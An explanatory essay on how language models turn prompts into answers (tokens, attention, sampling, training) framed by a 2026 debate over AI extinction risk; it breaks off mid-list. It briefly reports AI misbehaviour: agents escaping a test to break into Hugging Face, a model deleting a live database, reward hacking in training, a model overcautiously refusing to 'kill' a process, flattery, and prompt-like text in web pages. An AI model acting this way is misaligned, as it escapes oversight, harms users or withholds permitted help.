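# How large language models answer questions, and whether that makes them a serious threat to society

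## The claim in dispute and how to test it

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time by calculating what is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chat services that run on such models. Because models work this way, some people conclude that the technology cannot seriously threaten society. Others, including employees of the companies that build it, fear that its successors could kill everyone. The evening news covered the question after a resignation in September 2026.

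### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, left Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in making a model. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability and speeds up its own development. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed and said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within ten years.

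Recent break-ins had already made people receptive to the warning. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act as well as write, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* lists several more break-ins that became public over the following weeks.

Coxon and Hubinger both excluded current models from their warnings, which headlines tended to omit. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that "right now there's no risk of extinction" and that the worst current models could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that Hubinger pointed to Anthropic's own risk report for a similar assurance, though the article misreports his estimate as under 10 per cent. Coxon and his critics therefore agree that today's chatbots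 are not about to cause human extinction.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied two days after the thread in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepted Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think, but doubted that those people know much about how the world works outside their technical field. He argued that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need a way to kill every human, and said he had never seen a sophisticated account of how it would do so. He also argued that such warnings draw investors' money to the companies they concern, and that the resulting concentration of power is highly dangerous.

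Marcus still worries about the technology. His *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (24 October 2026) lists fake pornography of real people, phishing (messages that trick people out of passwords or money), disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacks that some were calling "Black October". He thought it "not hard" to argue that generative AI had on the whole made society worse off. He held a similar pair of views three years earlier. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he signed a call for a pause in AI development in March 2023, then declined to sign a statement about extinction.

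The science writer Philip Ball, in the magazine Prospect, objected that reporters had treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities on human extinction simply because they make the product. But Ball, too, calls the risks of AI "very real, and indeed already evident". He names a flood of machine-made junk text and images, the taking of other people's work, the energy used by data centres, lost jobs, and the hold a single industry gains over a society infatuated with its products. He also accepts that people with bad intentions could use AI to cause widespread harm.

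Emily Bender's position is the most instructive here because she thinks language models merely predict words, yet does not conclude that they are harmless. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings likely words together without understanding them. In a November interview, El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA*, she called for laws against fraud, disinformation, cybercrime and breaches of privacy, and for environmental rules on data centres. In her view, people who predict doom and people who predict plenty both describe an all-powerful machine as inevitable and close, which distracts lawmakers from the companies.

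Blunter dismissals came from within the industry. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had earlier called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change.

Coxon's thread is good evidence that people inside the labs are afraid, but much weaker evidence that they are right to be. Hubinger confirmed that the fear exists, as did Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, whose reply appears in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks the fear is sincere but the percentages are guesswork. He also rejects the popular theory that the warnings are advertising, because calls for pauses threaten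 the companies' growth and their plans to go public. Bender does see a commercial strategy in the warnings, and Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also doesn't trust the industry's account. Whether a company profits from a warning doesn't determine whether the warning is true.

The argument was still going on in late November, when the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) replied to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Alexander has estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction at between one in five and one in three.

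### What a language model is

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A common word such as "house" is usually one token, while a rare word may be split into several. Given some text, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 of these rounds.

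The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to write, although people often use the word for only the question they typed. It also includes the company's instructions (which the user normally never sees), the earlier part of the conversation, and any document the user has attached. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

Current models use billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn a prompt into a set of likelihoods. No programmer chooses their values. In pretraining, a computer runs the model over enormous quantities of existing text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Further training then shapes the model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

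Training sets a model's parameters, and they normally don't change when someone asks a question. If a chat service brings up a remark the user made last week, the program around the model has stored the remark and added it to the new prompt. The company may later train another version on stored conversations, but that happens in a separate round of training.

Coxon fears that "self-improving" AI systems will do more and more of the research and engineering needed to train their successors, until the cycle runs faster than people can supervise it. The term doesn't mean that a chatbot rewrites itself during ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to automate AI research and engineering, but Kantrowitz describes the full cycle as a research goal that the companies may or may not reach.

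### The model, the chat service and the agent

People say "AI" or "ChatGPT" for three different things, and a fair amount of the disagreement about danger comes from sliding between them.

The model alone only calculates likely tokens. A chat service puts that model behind a web page or an app and adds hidden instructions, filters, stored notes about the user and often a web search. Bender points out that companies also chose to have their chatbots write "I" and show the dots that mean a person is typing in a messaging app. She thinks such choices encourage users to imagine a mind behind the text. If she is right, part of a chatbot's influence over its users comes from design decisions that a company could reverse without changing the model's parameters.

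An agent is a model run in a loop by a program that engineers call the harness. The model writes a request, such as a command to open a file or fetch a web page. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes the next request. One speaker at a World Science Festival discussion credited the harness, with its loops and its tools for running code, with most of the progress of the last couple of years. That may understate the effect of changes in training over the same period, but what a system can do depends on the harness as well as the model.

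A model that only produces text can still do damage when its output is connected to other software. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) describes programmers who let a model write code without checking it and have connected the model to their company's live database. The model gets stuck and deletes the database. On a chat page, the same delete command would have been a line of text that someone could read and ignore. Here, a program passed it to a machine that ran it, using access rights that a person had granted. Carlini, who works at Anthropic and says that readers should weigh his opinions accordingly, comes close to endorsing Bender's advice never to connect a "random text generator" to anything that acts on the physical world.

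### What "a serious threat to society" can mean

The extinction statement that Marcus declined to sign in 2023 placed AI among "societal-scale risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war". That is one standard for a serious threat, and a technology would most naturally meet it by causing a single catastrophe. Technologies can also do grave damage in other ways, which require different evidence.

Individual harms can add up. If a service handles a hundred million conversations a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, there are a hundred bad outcomes a day, even though nearly every user would truthfully say the service works fine. The figures are invented, but Carlini reasons this way about lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged people, including a sixteen-year-old boy, to kill themselves.

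The threat from deliberate misuse depends on how much more a fraudster, a hacker or a would-be poisoner achieves with a model than with the other means available, and hardly at all on the average user.

The danger Coxon has in mind is loss of control, which covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The most extreme case is extinction. A far smaller one is agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company's servers.

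Another kind of harm is damage to work and institutions, such as people losing their livelihoods, a few companies gaining control over what everyone reads, and public records and debates filling up with text that nobody takes responsibility for. These harms can happen even when the technology works as intended. Carlini borrows a distinction from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* between technology that harms because it fails and technology that harms because it works. A model that does an office job cheaply and well is clearly the second kind.

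Some harms that people blame on "AI" do not come from language models. The list in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* begins with wrongful arrests, which typically involve face recognition, and includes deepfake pornography, which is made with image and video generators. These harms are serious, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous a system that answers questions is.

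Carlini thinks nobody has to choose between present harms and future ones. People who live beside a coal power station complain about the ash, people further away worry about the climate, and he sees the two groups as natural allies. Jack Stilgoe, whom Ball quotes in Prospect, fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" will draw effort away from governing the technology that already exists. Carlini is surely right that both kinds of risk can be real at once, but legislators have limited attention, so Stilgoe's point would hold even if the distant risk were real.

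### Four questions for any claimed harm

Since the word "threat" covers so much, it helps to put the same questions to each particular claim:

1. What would the system have to do?
2. Is producing text enough, or does the harm also need further training, tools, permissions or people who rely on the output?
3. What has anyone measured?
4. What stands between the output and the harm?

A claim that leaves the first question unanswered is hard to assess, and this is a large part of Marcus's complaint about claims of extinction. Some forecasters do answer it. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Pinker attacks, an AI spreads factories across the prairies and icecaps, releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. The scenario consists of steps, so even a critic who finds it absurd can ask what abilities and equipment each step would require.

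The second question separates cases that look alike. In Carlini's deleted-database case, the model needed a harness and access rights to do the damage. A phishing email can do harm without either, because the recipient takes the harmful step by clicking. Bad medical advice also does harm through a person who believes it, so how far people trust a chatbot can matter as much as how often it is wrong.

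The evidence in this field runs from controlled experiments and counts of real incidents, through tests in artificial settings, to allegations in lawsuits and experts' personal estimates. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate, based on considered judgement rather than an experiment. The sceptics' lists need the same scrutiny. Marcus includes damage to employment on his list, though he adds that the effects so far have been more modest than some people expected.

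The last question is about obstacles, which are often ordinary, such as a backup copy of the database, a spam filter, or an editor who checks a quotation before printing it. Ball thinks that AI could in principle help someone build a biological weapon but that this "could be hard to implement in practice". Obstacles can also be poorly maintained. During the October hacks, Jason Clinton of Anthropic urged security chiefs to ask their boards for help, "not for ai, for the basics". Some obstacles are only limits on what the model can do. Coxon told CNN that today's models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people. Unlike a backup copy, that protection would stop working as models improve.

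## How a model turns a question into an answer

When someone types "What is the capital of France?" into a chat page, the answer "Paris." appears a second later. In that time, a program builds a prompt around the question, turns the prompt into numbers and runs the model about three times: once for "Paris", once for the full stop and once for an invisible token that ends the reply. A hard question goes through the same steps, but the program usually runs the model many more times.

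OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the sizes of their flagship models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek does. Anyone can download the parameters of Pro and Flash, the two models described in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### What the model receives

The model receives more than the six words the user typed. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, shows what a chat service adds to this question. The service starts with a marker for the company's instructions, followed by the instructions themselves (two sentences asking for a helpful assistant that answers concisely and correctly), a marker that opens the user's turn, and then the question. Engineers call the company's part the system prompt. Real system prompts are much longer. The one for Claude Opus 4 had about 1,700 words and covered topics as different as the length of bullet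 points and refusing to give information that could help make chemical weapons.

Even a setting that looks like a technical control can turn out to be partly a paragraph of English. DeepSeek's models have three levels of effort, and for the highest the program inserts an instruction into the system prompt that demands thoroughness "with no shortcuts permitted". (DeepSeek also trained the model differently for each level, so the paragraph doesn't do all the work.)

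A script then joins the messages into one long string and adds a marker after the question to show where the assistant's turn starts. The model continues text, and after that marker the most likely continuation is an answer. Jurafsky and Martin explain that answers are probable continuations of questions because the training text contains so many questions followed by answers, for example in lists of frequently asked questions. Without the markers, a base model, which has had only pretraining, could just as well continue with another question, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", as on a quiz sheet.

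A company can change how its chatbot behaves in an afternoon by writing instructions into the prompt, without retraining the model. Users can also influence its answers by including worked examples. Jurafsky and Martin note that even examples with wrong answers can improve the results, apparently because examples mainly show the task and the format.

The model receives the instructions, the question and any attached document as one sequence of tokens. The markers separate these parts only to the extent that training has taught the model to treat them differently, so the model can follow an instruction in a document over one from the company. If a program leaves out a marker by mistake, the model may also continue writing the user's side of the conversation.

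### Splitting the text into tokens

A small program called a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The France question itself becomes about seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark.

The usual way to make the list is byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, or the bytes that computers store them as, and finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large sample of text. It adds the joined pair to the list and repeats until the list is long enough. Rarer words never get their own entry and stay in pieces. *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models* (Breeden, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might split into "un", "happi" and "ness".

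The size of the vocabulary is a compromise. With a vocabulary of single letters, the model could write any word, but "France" would take six rounds and six places in the context window. A larger vocabulary makes texts shorter, but the model needs a separate set of numbers for every entry and learns little about entries that rarely occur in training. Breeden puts a modern vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-V4 has about 128,000. The extra entries add almost nothing to the size of a model as large as DeepSeek's, since the input table for Pro holds roughly 0.9 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters. In a model with only a billion parameters and shorter vectors, the same vocabulary could easily take up a quarter of them.

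Text also takes fewer tokens in the languages that were most common in the text used to build the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German heading of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia). A German user therefore fills the context window faster than an English one, and pays more where a company charges by the token.

Tokenization also causes models to miscount letters. Earlier chat models were known for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. The tokenizer turns the word into one number or a few, which don't show its letters. A model can still learn spellings from the many texts that spell words out, but it has to recall them, while a person can look at the word. Models that write out the letters one by one before counting them avoid most of these mistakes. Letter counting is a poor guide to how well a model does other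 tasks, since few of them depend on individual letters.

### Vectors for words and positions

A token's number is only a label, so token 4,000 has no more in common with token 4,001 than with any other. The model first replaces each label with a vector, a list of numbers, which has 7,168 entries in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Training gives similar vectors to tokens used in similar ways, so what the model has learned about "cat" partly carries over to "dog".

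Each token starts with a fixed vector, so "capital" has the same 7,168 numbers whether the text is about France, investors or upper-case letters. The later layers have to determine which meaning applies from the neighbouring words.

Word order has to be encoded separately, because the averaging that comes next would otherwise ignore it. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three vectors. Early models added another vector for each position. This works badly on texts longer than those used in training, since a model trained only on shorter texts has never processed a token at position 10,000. Most recent models use rotary position embedding instead. It rotates parts of the vectors by an angle that grows with the position, so that when the model compares two tokens, the result depends on how far apart they are. Breeden points out that distance is usually what matters, because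 a verb relates to its subject in the same way on page 1 and on page 50.

Rotation alone doesn't make a model good at long texts. DeepSeek began training with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million.

### Attention

An operation called attention lets each token's vector take in information from the tokens before it. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues made attention the core of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

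From every token's vector the model computes three new ones, the query, the key and the value, by multiplying it with three tables of learned numbers. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Language Modeling, Transformers* gloss the query as "What am I looking for?", the key as "What do I contain?" and the value as "What do I provide?" Breeden dislikes the terms, which come from databases, because nothing here searches a database. In his description the model takes a weighted average, and the queries and keys serve to work out the weights. The usual formula is:

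Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, stacked into tables, and d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

A prompt of two tokens, "France" and "?", is enough to show the calculation. The vectors here are invented and have two entries each. The question mark has the query (2, 1) and the key (1, −1), and "France" has the key (1, 2).

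1. Multiply the query with each key, entry by entry, and add up. "France" scores 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, and the question mark scores 2×1 + 1×(−1) = 1.
2. Divide by √2, which is about 1.41. The scores become 2.83 and 0.71. This keeps them from growing too large when the vectors are long.
3. Apply softmax. The powers of e are 16.9 and 2.0, so "France" gets 89 per cent of the weight and the question mark 11 per cent.
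4. Average the values with these weights. If the value of "France" is (10, 0) and that of the question mark is (0, 10), the result is (8.9, 1.1).

The model adds this result to the vector at the question mark, which now carries mostly information from "France". No information flows from the question mark back to "France", because a model that writes from left to right lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

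A single set of tables would capture only one kind of relation between words, so each layer has many sets, called heads, that work in parallel. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 128 per layer. No one assigns a head its function, but researchers who examined trained models found some heads that follow grammatical links and others that connect a pronoun with its noun. According to Breeden, these heads only partly match what linguists describe.

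Attention takes much more computation as texts get longer, because it compares every token with every earlier one. That means about half a million comparisons for a thousand tokens and about 500 billion for a million. DeepSeek reduces this work by compressing the text. Some layers combine every four tokens into one entry and use only the 1,024 entries that match best, while others combine every 128 tokens into one. The most recent 128 tokens always stay available in full. With a prompt of a million tokens, each selective layer uses fewer than one in 200 of its 250,000 entries. At that length, Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation for each new token as the company's previous model.

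### Facts overlooked in long prompts

Long prompts can also make attention less reliable. The weights always add up to 100 per cent, so a large amount of irrelevant text can leave little weight for the relevant text. Suppose one token has a score of 6 and all the others have 0. Among a hundred others, it gets 80 per cent of the weight. Among a million others, it gets 0.04 per cent. Trained models counter this by giving the right tokens much higher scores and by selecting entries, as DeepSeek does, but this doesn't always work. A chatbot can therefore summarise a long contract correctly but miss the exception on page 300.

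DeepSeek measured the effect with a test in which the model has to find particular passages in a long conversation. Performance stayed stable up to about 128,000 tokens and got visibly worse after that. Pro, at its highest effort, answered 62 per cent of the questions correctly on CorpusQA, a test closer to real use, with prompts of a million tokens. DeepSeek measured 72 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 54 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model can get such questions wrong for several reasons, so the scores don't measure attention alone. They do show that the amount of text a context window can hold is a poor guide to how well the model will use that text.

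### Feed-forward layers and depth

After attention has moved information between positions, a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a table of learned numbers, applies a function whose graph is not a straight line, and multiplies the result by a second table. In the simplest version, the function replaces every negative number with zero.

That step lets the model respond to combinations. For example, one entry of the vector might be 1 when the text is about a capital city, and another might be 1 when it is about France. A unit that adds the two entries, subtracts one and sets any negative result to zero gives 1 if both topics are present and 0 if only one is. Adding and multiplying by fixed numbers alone could not do this, and without the step a hundred layers could do no more than one.

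Each layer of the transformer consists of attention and a feed-forward network. Each layer adds its result to the existing vector, so information from early layers can remain until the end.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used for each token | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Layers | 43 | 61 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 4,096 | 7,168 |
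| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Pretraining text | 32 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |

The gap between the first two rows comes from a design called mixture of experts. Each layer of Pro has 384 alternative feed-forward blocks, and the model sends each token through only six of them, plus one that every token passes through. A company gets the storage capacity of a very large model for the running cost of a much smaller one, but the company still needs enough memory for all the parameters. DeepSeek says the design also made training unstable until its engineers found two workarounds.

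Size matters most for obscure facts. The capital of France will have appeared thousands of times in either model's training data. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, Pro at its highest effort got 58 per cent right and Flash 34 per cent, a gap DeepSeek attributes to Pro's larger number of parameters. Their scores in mathematics and programming are much closer.

### From scores to probabilities

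After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position. It compares this vector with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score, or logit. DeepSeek-V4 produces about 128,000 logits. Softmax, the function from the attention step, turns them into probabilities.

If a model had only four candidates for the first token of its reply, their logits might be 6 for "Paris", 3 for "The", 2 for "It" and 1 for "Lyon". Raising e to each logit gives 403.4, 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 433.6. Dividing each result by this total gives probabilities of 93.0, 4.6, 1.7 and 0.6 per cent.

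These percentages describe the next piece of wording, so they do not mean that the model is 93 per cent sure that Paris is the capital of France. "The" would probably lead to "The capital of France is Paris", which is just as correct, and "It" could lead to "It is Paris". When a fact can be worded in many ways, its probability is spread over all of them.

Before applying softmax, the program can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 increases the differences between the logits, and a temperature above 1 reduces them.

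| First token | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 99.7% | 93.0% | 69.4% |
| The | 3 | 0.2% | 4.6% | 15.5% |
| It | 2 | 0.03% | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Lyon | 1 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 5.7% |

At temperature 1, about one reply in 160 would begin with "Lyon". At temperature 2 it would be one in 18, and at 0.5 about one in 22,000. A low temperature therefore prevents nearly all wrong answers to this question, but it never changes the order of the candidates. If a model gives a wrong answer the highest logit, a lower temperature makes it give that answer more often.

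### Choosing a token

The simplest rule, called greedy decoding, is to always pick the most probable token. It suits questions with one right answer and makes replies predictable. In longer texts it tends to produce dull, repetitive prose. Once a sentence has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes more probable, and greedy decoding cannot break the loop.

Greedy decoding sometimes gives different replies to the same prompt, although in theory it should always give the same one. This happens because computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how many other users' requests the machine is handling at the time. DeepSeek wrote software to remove this source of variation.

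Most chat services use sampling instead, which means choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. This makes the text more varied, but unsuitable tokens can be chosen fairly often even when each one is very unlikely, because there are so many of them. If 127,900 unsuitable tokens each had a probability of one in ten million, together they would account for 1.3 per cent of choices, and an answer of 400 tokens would contain five of them on average. Jurafsky and Martin therefore say that plain random sampling doesn't work well, and recommend lowering the temperature or cutting off the unlikely tokens.

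Two ways to cut are common. Top-k keeps a fixed number of candidates, say the 50 most probable. Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the France example, top-p with p at 0.95 keeps "Paris" and "The", which together have 97.7 per cent, and drops "It" and "Lyon". After rescaling, "Paris" has 95.3 per cent. Top-p has the advantage of leaving almost no choice where one token is nearly certain, but many options where hundreds of words would do, as at the start of a story. Both methods can throw away a good but unusual word.

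The textbook's advice seems to fit current models less well than it fitted older ones. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1 for V4, which is plain random sampling with no tokens cut off. The later stages of training probably concentrate so much probability on suitable tokens that the unsuitable ones no longer add up to much. For a version released in August 2026, DeepSeek recommends a top-p of 0.95 when the model works as an agent, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models. This may be because a single odd token does more harm in a computer command than in a paragraph of prose.

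A program can also lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared, to discourage repetition. Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* describes a presence penalty, which is the same however often a token has occurred, and a frequency penalty, which grows with each use. Either can make the output worse when repetition is necessary, as in an article about France that has to keep using the word "France", or computer code that needs the same brackets many times.

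### Repeating and stopping

Suppose the program picks "Paris". In the next round a full stop is very probable, and after the full stop the most probable token is a special one that marks the end of the reply. The program picks it, stops, and shows the user "Paris."

To avoid repeating the whole calculation for every token, the program stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, which don't change when a new one is added to the end, and computes only what is new. A chatbot given a long document therefore pauses while it processes the whole prompt, then writes quickly because it adds only one token at a time. DeepSeek also keeps stored results on disk so that requests beginning with the same text can reuse them.

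Each choice becomes part of the text on which the next ones depend. If the program had drawn "Lyon", the model might have continued with "is the capital of France", since that follows smoothly, or it might have corrected itself in the next sentence. The basic loop can't go back and delete the word, so an unlucky draw early in an answer can skew everything after it.

The same dependence can help, because a model that first writes a chain of thought can use the intermediate results in its answer. On problems from a mathematics competition held in February 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 32 per cent without a chain of thought and 94 per cent with one. On short factual questions, the same change raised the score only from 45 to 46 per cent, though the highest effort level reached 58. Writing out the steps helps a great deal with calculation, but it mostly doesn't supply facts the model lacks.

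In an ordinary conversation, DeepSeek's program deletes the working text when the user sends the next message, which saves space. If the user then asks how the model arrived at its earlier answer, the model writes a new explanation, because the working text is no longer in the prompt.

An answer can end too early or too late. Programs set a maximum length, and an answer that reaches it breaks off mid-sentence. If the model doesn't produce the end token when it should, it keeps adding to the answer, or writes the user's next question and answers that too.

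### Web pages in the prompt

Training fixed the model's parameters before anyone asked for the capital of France. The capital is still Paris, but the city may have a new mayor since training, so many chat services search the web for current information.

DeepSeek has the model itself decide whether a search is needed. The program adds a special token after the user's question, then either searches or has the model answer directly, depending on what the model predicts next. After a different special token, the model writes the search terms. An ordinary search engine then finds pages, and the program puts their text, or the passages that seem most relevant, in the prompt with the question. This text goes through the same steps as the rest of the prompt, from tokens to vectors to attention, and the model keeps no trace of it once it leaves the prompt.

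Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In the simple form, the program searches once, before the model starts to answer. DeepSeek's chatbot works this way in its fast mode. In its thinking mode, the model can trigger more searches and open pages while answering, which is a form of tool use. In DeepSeek's tests, repeated searching gave better answers, especially to complicated questions, and cost only slightly more.

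With retrieval, the quality of an answer depends on the pages the search returns. If the search returns an outdated article about the mayor, the model becomes more likely to give the former mayor's name, and the link may make the reply seem more trustworthy. Even when the right page is in the prompt, the model can fail to use the sentence that contains the answer. A page can also contain text written to look like instructions, and this text ends up in the same sequence of tokens as the company's own instructions.

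### Models that do not write from left to right

Writing one token after another is a design choice. Jurafsky and Martin call left-to-right models the most common kind in use today, but diffusion language models work differently. A diffusion model typically starts with a row of blanks. In each pass, it predicts tokens for all the blanks at once, and the program keeps the most probable predictions. Further passes fill in the rest. Some versions can also replace tokens they filled in earlier. Google presented an experimental diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025.

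Such a model also works by giving probabilities to tokens, but it can write the end of a sentence before the beginning, so it doesn't only predict the next word. Its main appeal is speed, since one pass can produce many tokens. But it can't reuse stored keys and values as easily when any position may still change, and it has to set the space for the answer in advance. A characteristic mistake is to mix parts of different answers. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both good answers and the model fills in two blanks in the same pass, it can end up with "Los York".

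## How training decides which answers are likely

In the France example, "Paris" had a logit of 6 and "Lyon" a logit of 1. These logits come from the model's parameters, which a company sets by training the model in several stages. Each stage adjusts the parameters to improve a score given to the model's output, but the score doesn't measure the same thing in every stage.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, the computer scores each prediction of the next token in existing text. The score is called the loss, and lower is better:

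loss = −log(probability given to the true next token)

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token. A probability of 5 per cent gives a loss of 3.0, 50 per cent gives 0.69, and 100 per cent gives zero. The computer averages the loss over many tokens. After each prediction it continues with the real text, even where the model gave another token a higher probability.

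This formula heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose that 70 per cent of the texts with a certain beginning continue with one word and 30 per cent with another. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that gives them 99 and 1 per cent has an average loss of 1.39. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

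A procedure called backpropagation works back from the output through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. If the model gave the true token a probability of 5 per cent, that token's logit gets an upward push of 0.95, the difference between 5 and 100 per cent, and every other logit gets a downward push equal to its own token's probability. If the true token already had 99 per cent, the upward push is only 0.01, so text that the model predicts well hardly changes the model.

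Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a model can learn by predicting text. Predicting the end of "The square root of 4 is 2" takes a little mathematics, and predicting who wrote *A Room of One's Own* takes a fact about Virginia Woolf. But because the loss measures whether the model predicted the text, regardless of what the text claims, a model that often reads "The professor said that he" may also learn to associate professors only with men.

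### Base models and questions

A model that has had only pretraining continues the text of a question rather than treating it as a request. The journalist Kelsey Piper showed this in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) with GPT-2, a small base model that OpenAI released in 2019. She typed "who was the president in 1880", and GPT-2 continued as if her sentence were unfinished. In the style of a history textbook, it added the invented claims that this president was the first ever to resign under fire and had won election to Congress in 1887.

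Piper then asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, and GPT-2 produced a story about a Mrs Taylor who buried "the old question among the old documents". When Piper told it to say something incredibly racist, it continued her words as if they were the start of somebody's remark, adding a complaint about people who call others racist. A chat model would normally refuse, but GPT-2 had never been trained to obey or refuse such a request.

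GPT-2 is a very weak model, as Piper admits, and a larger base model would make fewer factual mistakes. The form of the prompt also matters a lot. Jurafsky and Martin suggest writing "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", after which "Charles" and then "Darwin" become likely tokens. So a base model can fail to give an answer it has learned when someone just asks the question normally.

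### Instruction tuning

Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model. For a chat model, it usually starts with instruction tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining but on a much smaller collection of requests and suitable responses. The requests might include translating a sentence into Chinese or summarising a news report. The model is still learning to imitate text, but the text it imitates now consists entirely of responses to requests, so a response becomes the likely continuation of a request.

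The habit extends to requests that the collection doesn't contain. Few people, if any, have ever answered a history question in iambic pentameter on request, yet Claude did so for Piper, naming Rutherford B. Hayes. (When she asked Claude to criticise the poem, it objected that "Rutherford" doesn't fit the metre.)

### Training on preferences

For many requests, picking the better of two responses is easier than writing a perfect one. Preference training uses such judgements. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, someone asks how to embezzle money. One response says that embezzlement is a felony and declines to help, while the other begins by recommending fake expense reports. The person comparing them marks the first as accepted and the second as rejected.

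The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) describes how OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT. Engineers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer by giving each one a score. In the usual formula, a one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The chat model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the computer changes the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

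A language model can also be the judge. For the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare pairs of responses. It ran every comparison four times and shuffled the order, since a judge may favour whichever response comes first. DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure the winning and losing responses had similar lengths overall, so the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer responses just for being long.

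That precaution makes sense, because human judges seem to prefer longer responses even when a shorter one has the same information. The New Atlantis lists evasiveness and flattery as other side effects. It mentions a Meta model that refused to help "kill" a computer process, an ordinary technical term, on the grounds that killing is wrong. GPT-4 scored 90 per cent on an economics exam before preference training and 77 per cent after it, although its results across a wide range of tests stayed about the same.

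A reward model only approximates what people want, so a chat model can learn to get high scores without giving better responses. DeepSeek saw this "reward hacking" when it trained for too long on preference scores, so it used those scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

### Rewarding correct answers

Some tasks don't need a judge's opinion. A program can compare the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the model's code and see whether it passes a set of tests. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning of this kind directly to a base model, without instruction tuning first, and called the result R1-Zero. A single question is enough to show the method:

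1. The model writes 16 answers to the question. Because of sampling, they differ.
2. A program gives each right answer 1 point and each wrong answer 0. If four are right, the average is 0.25.
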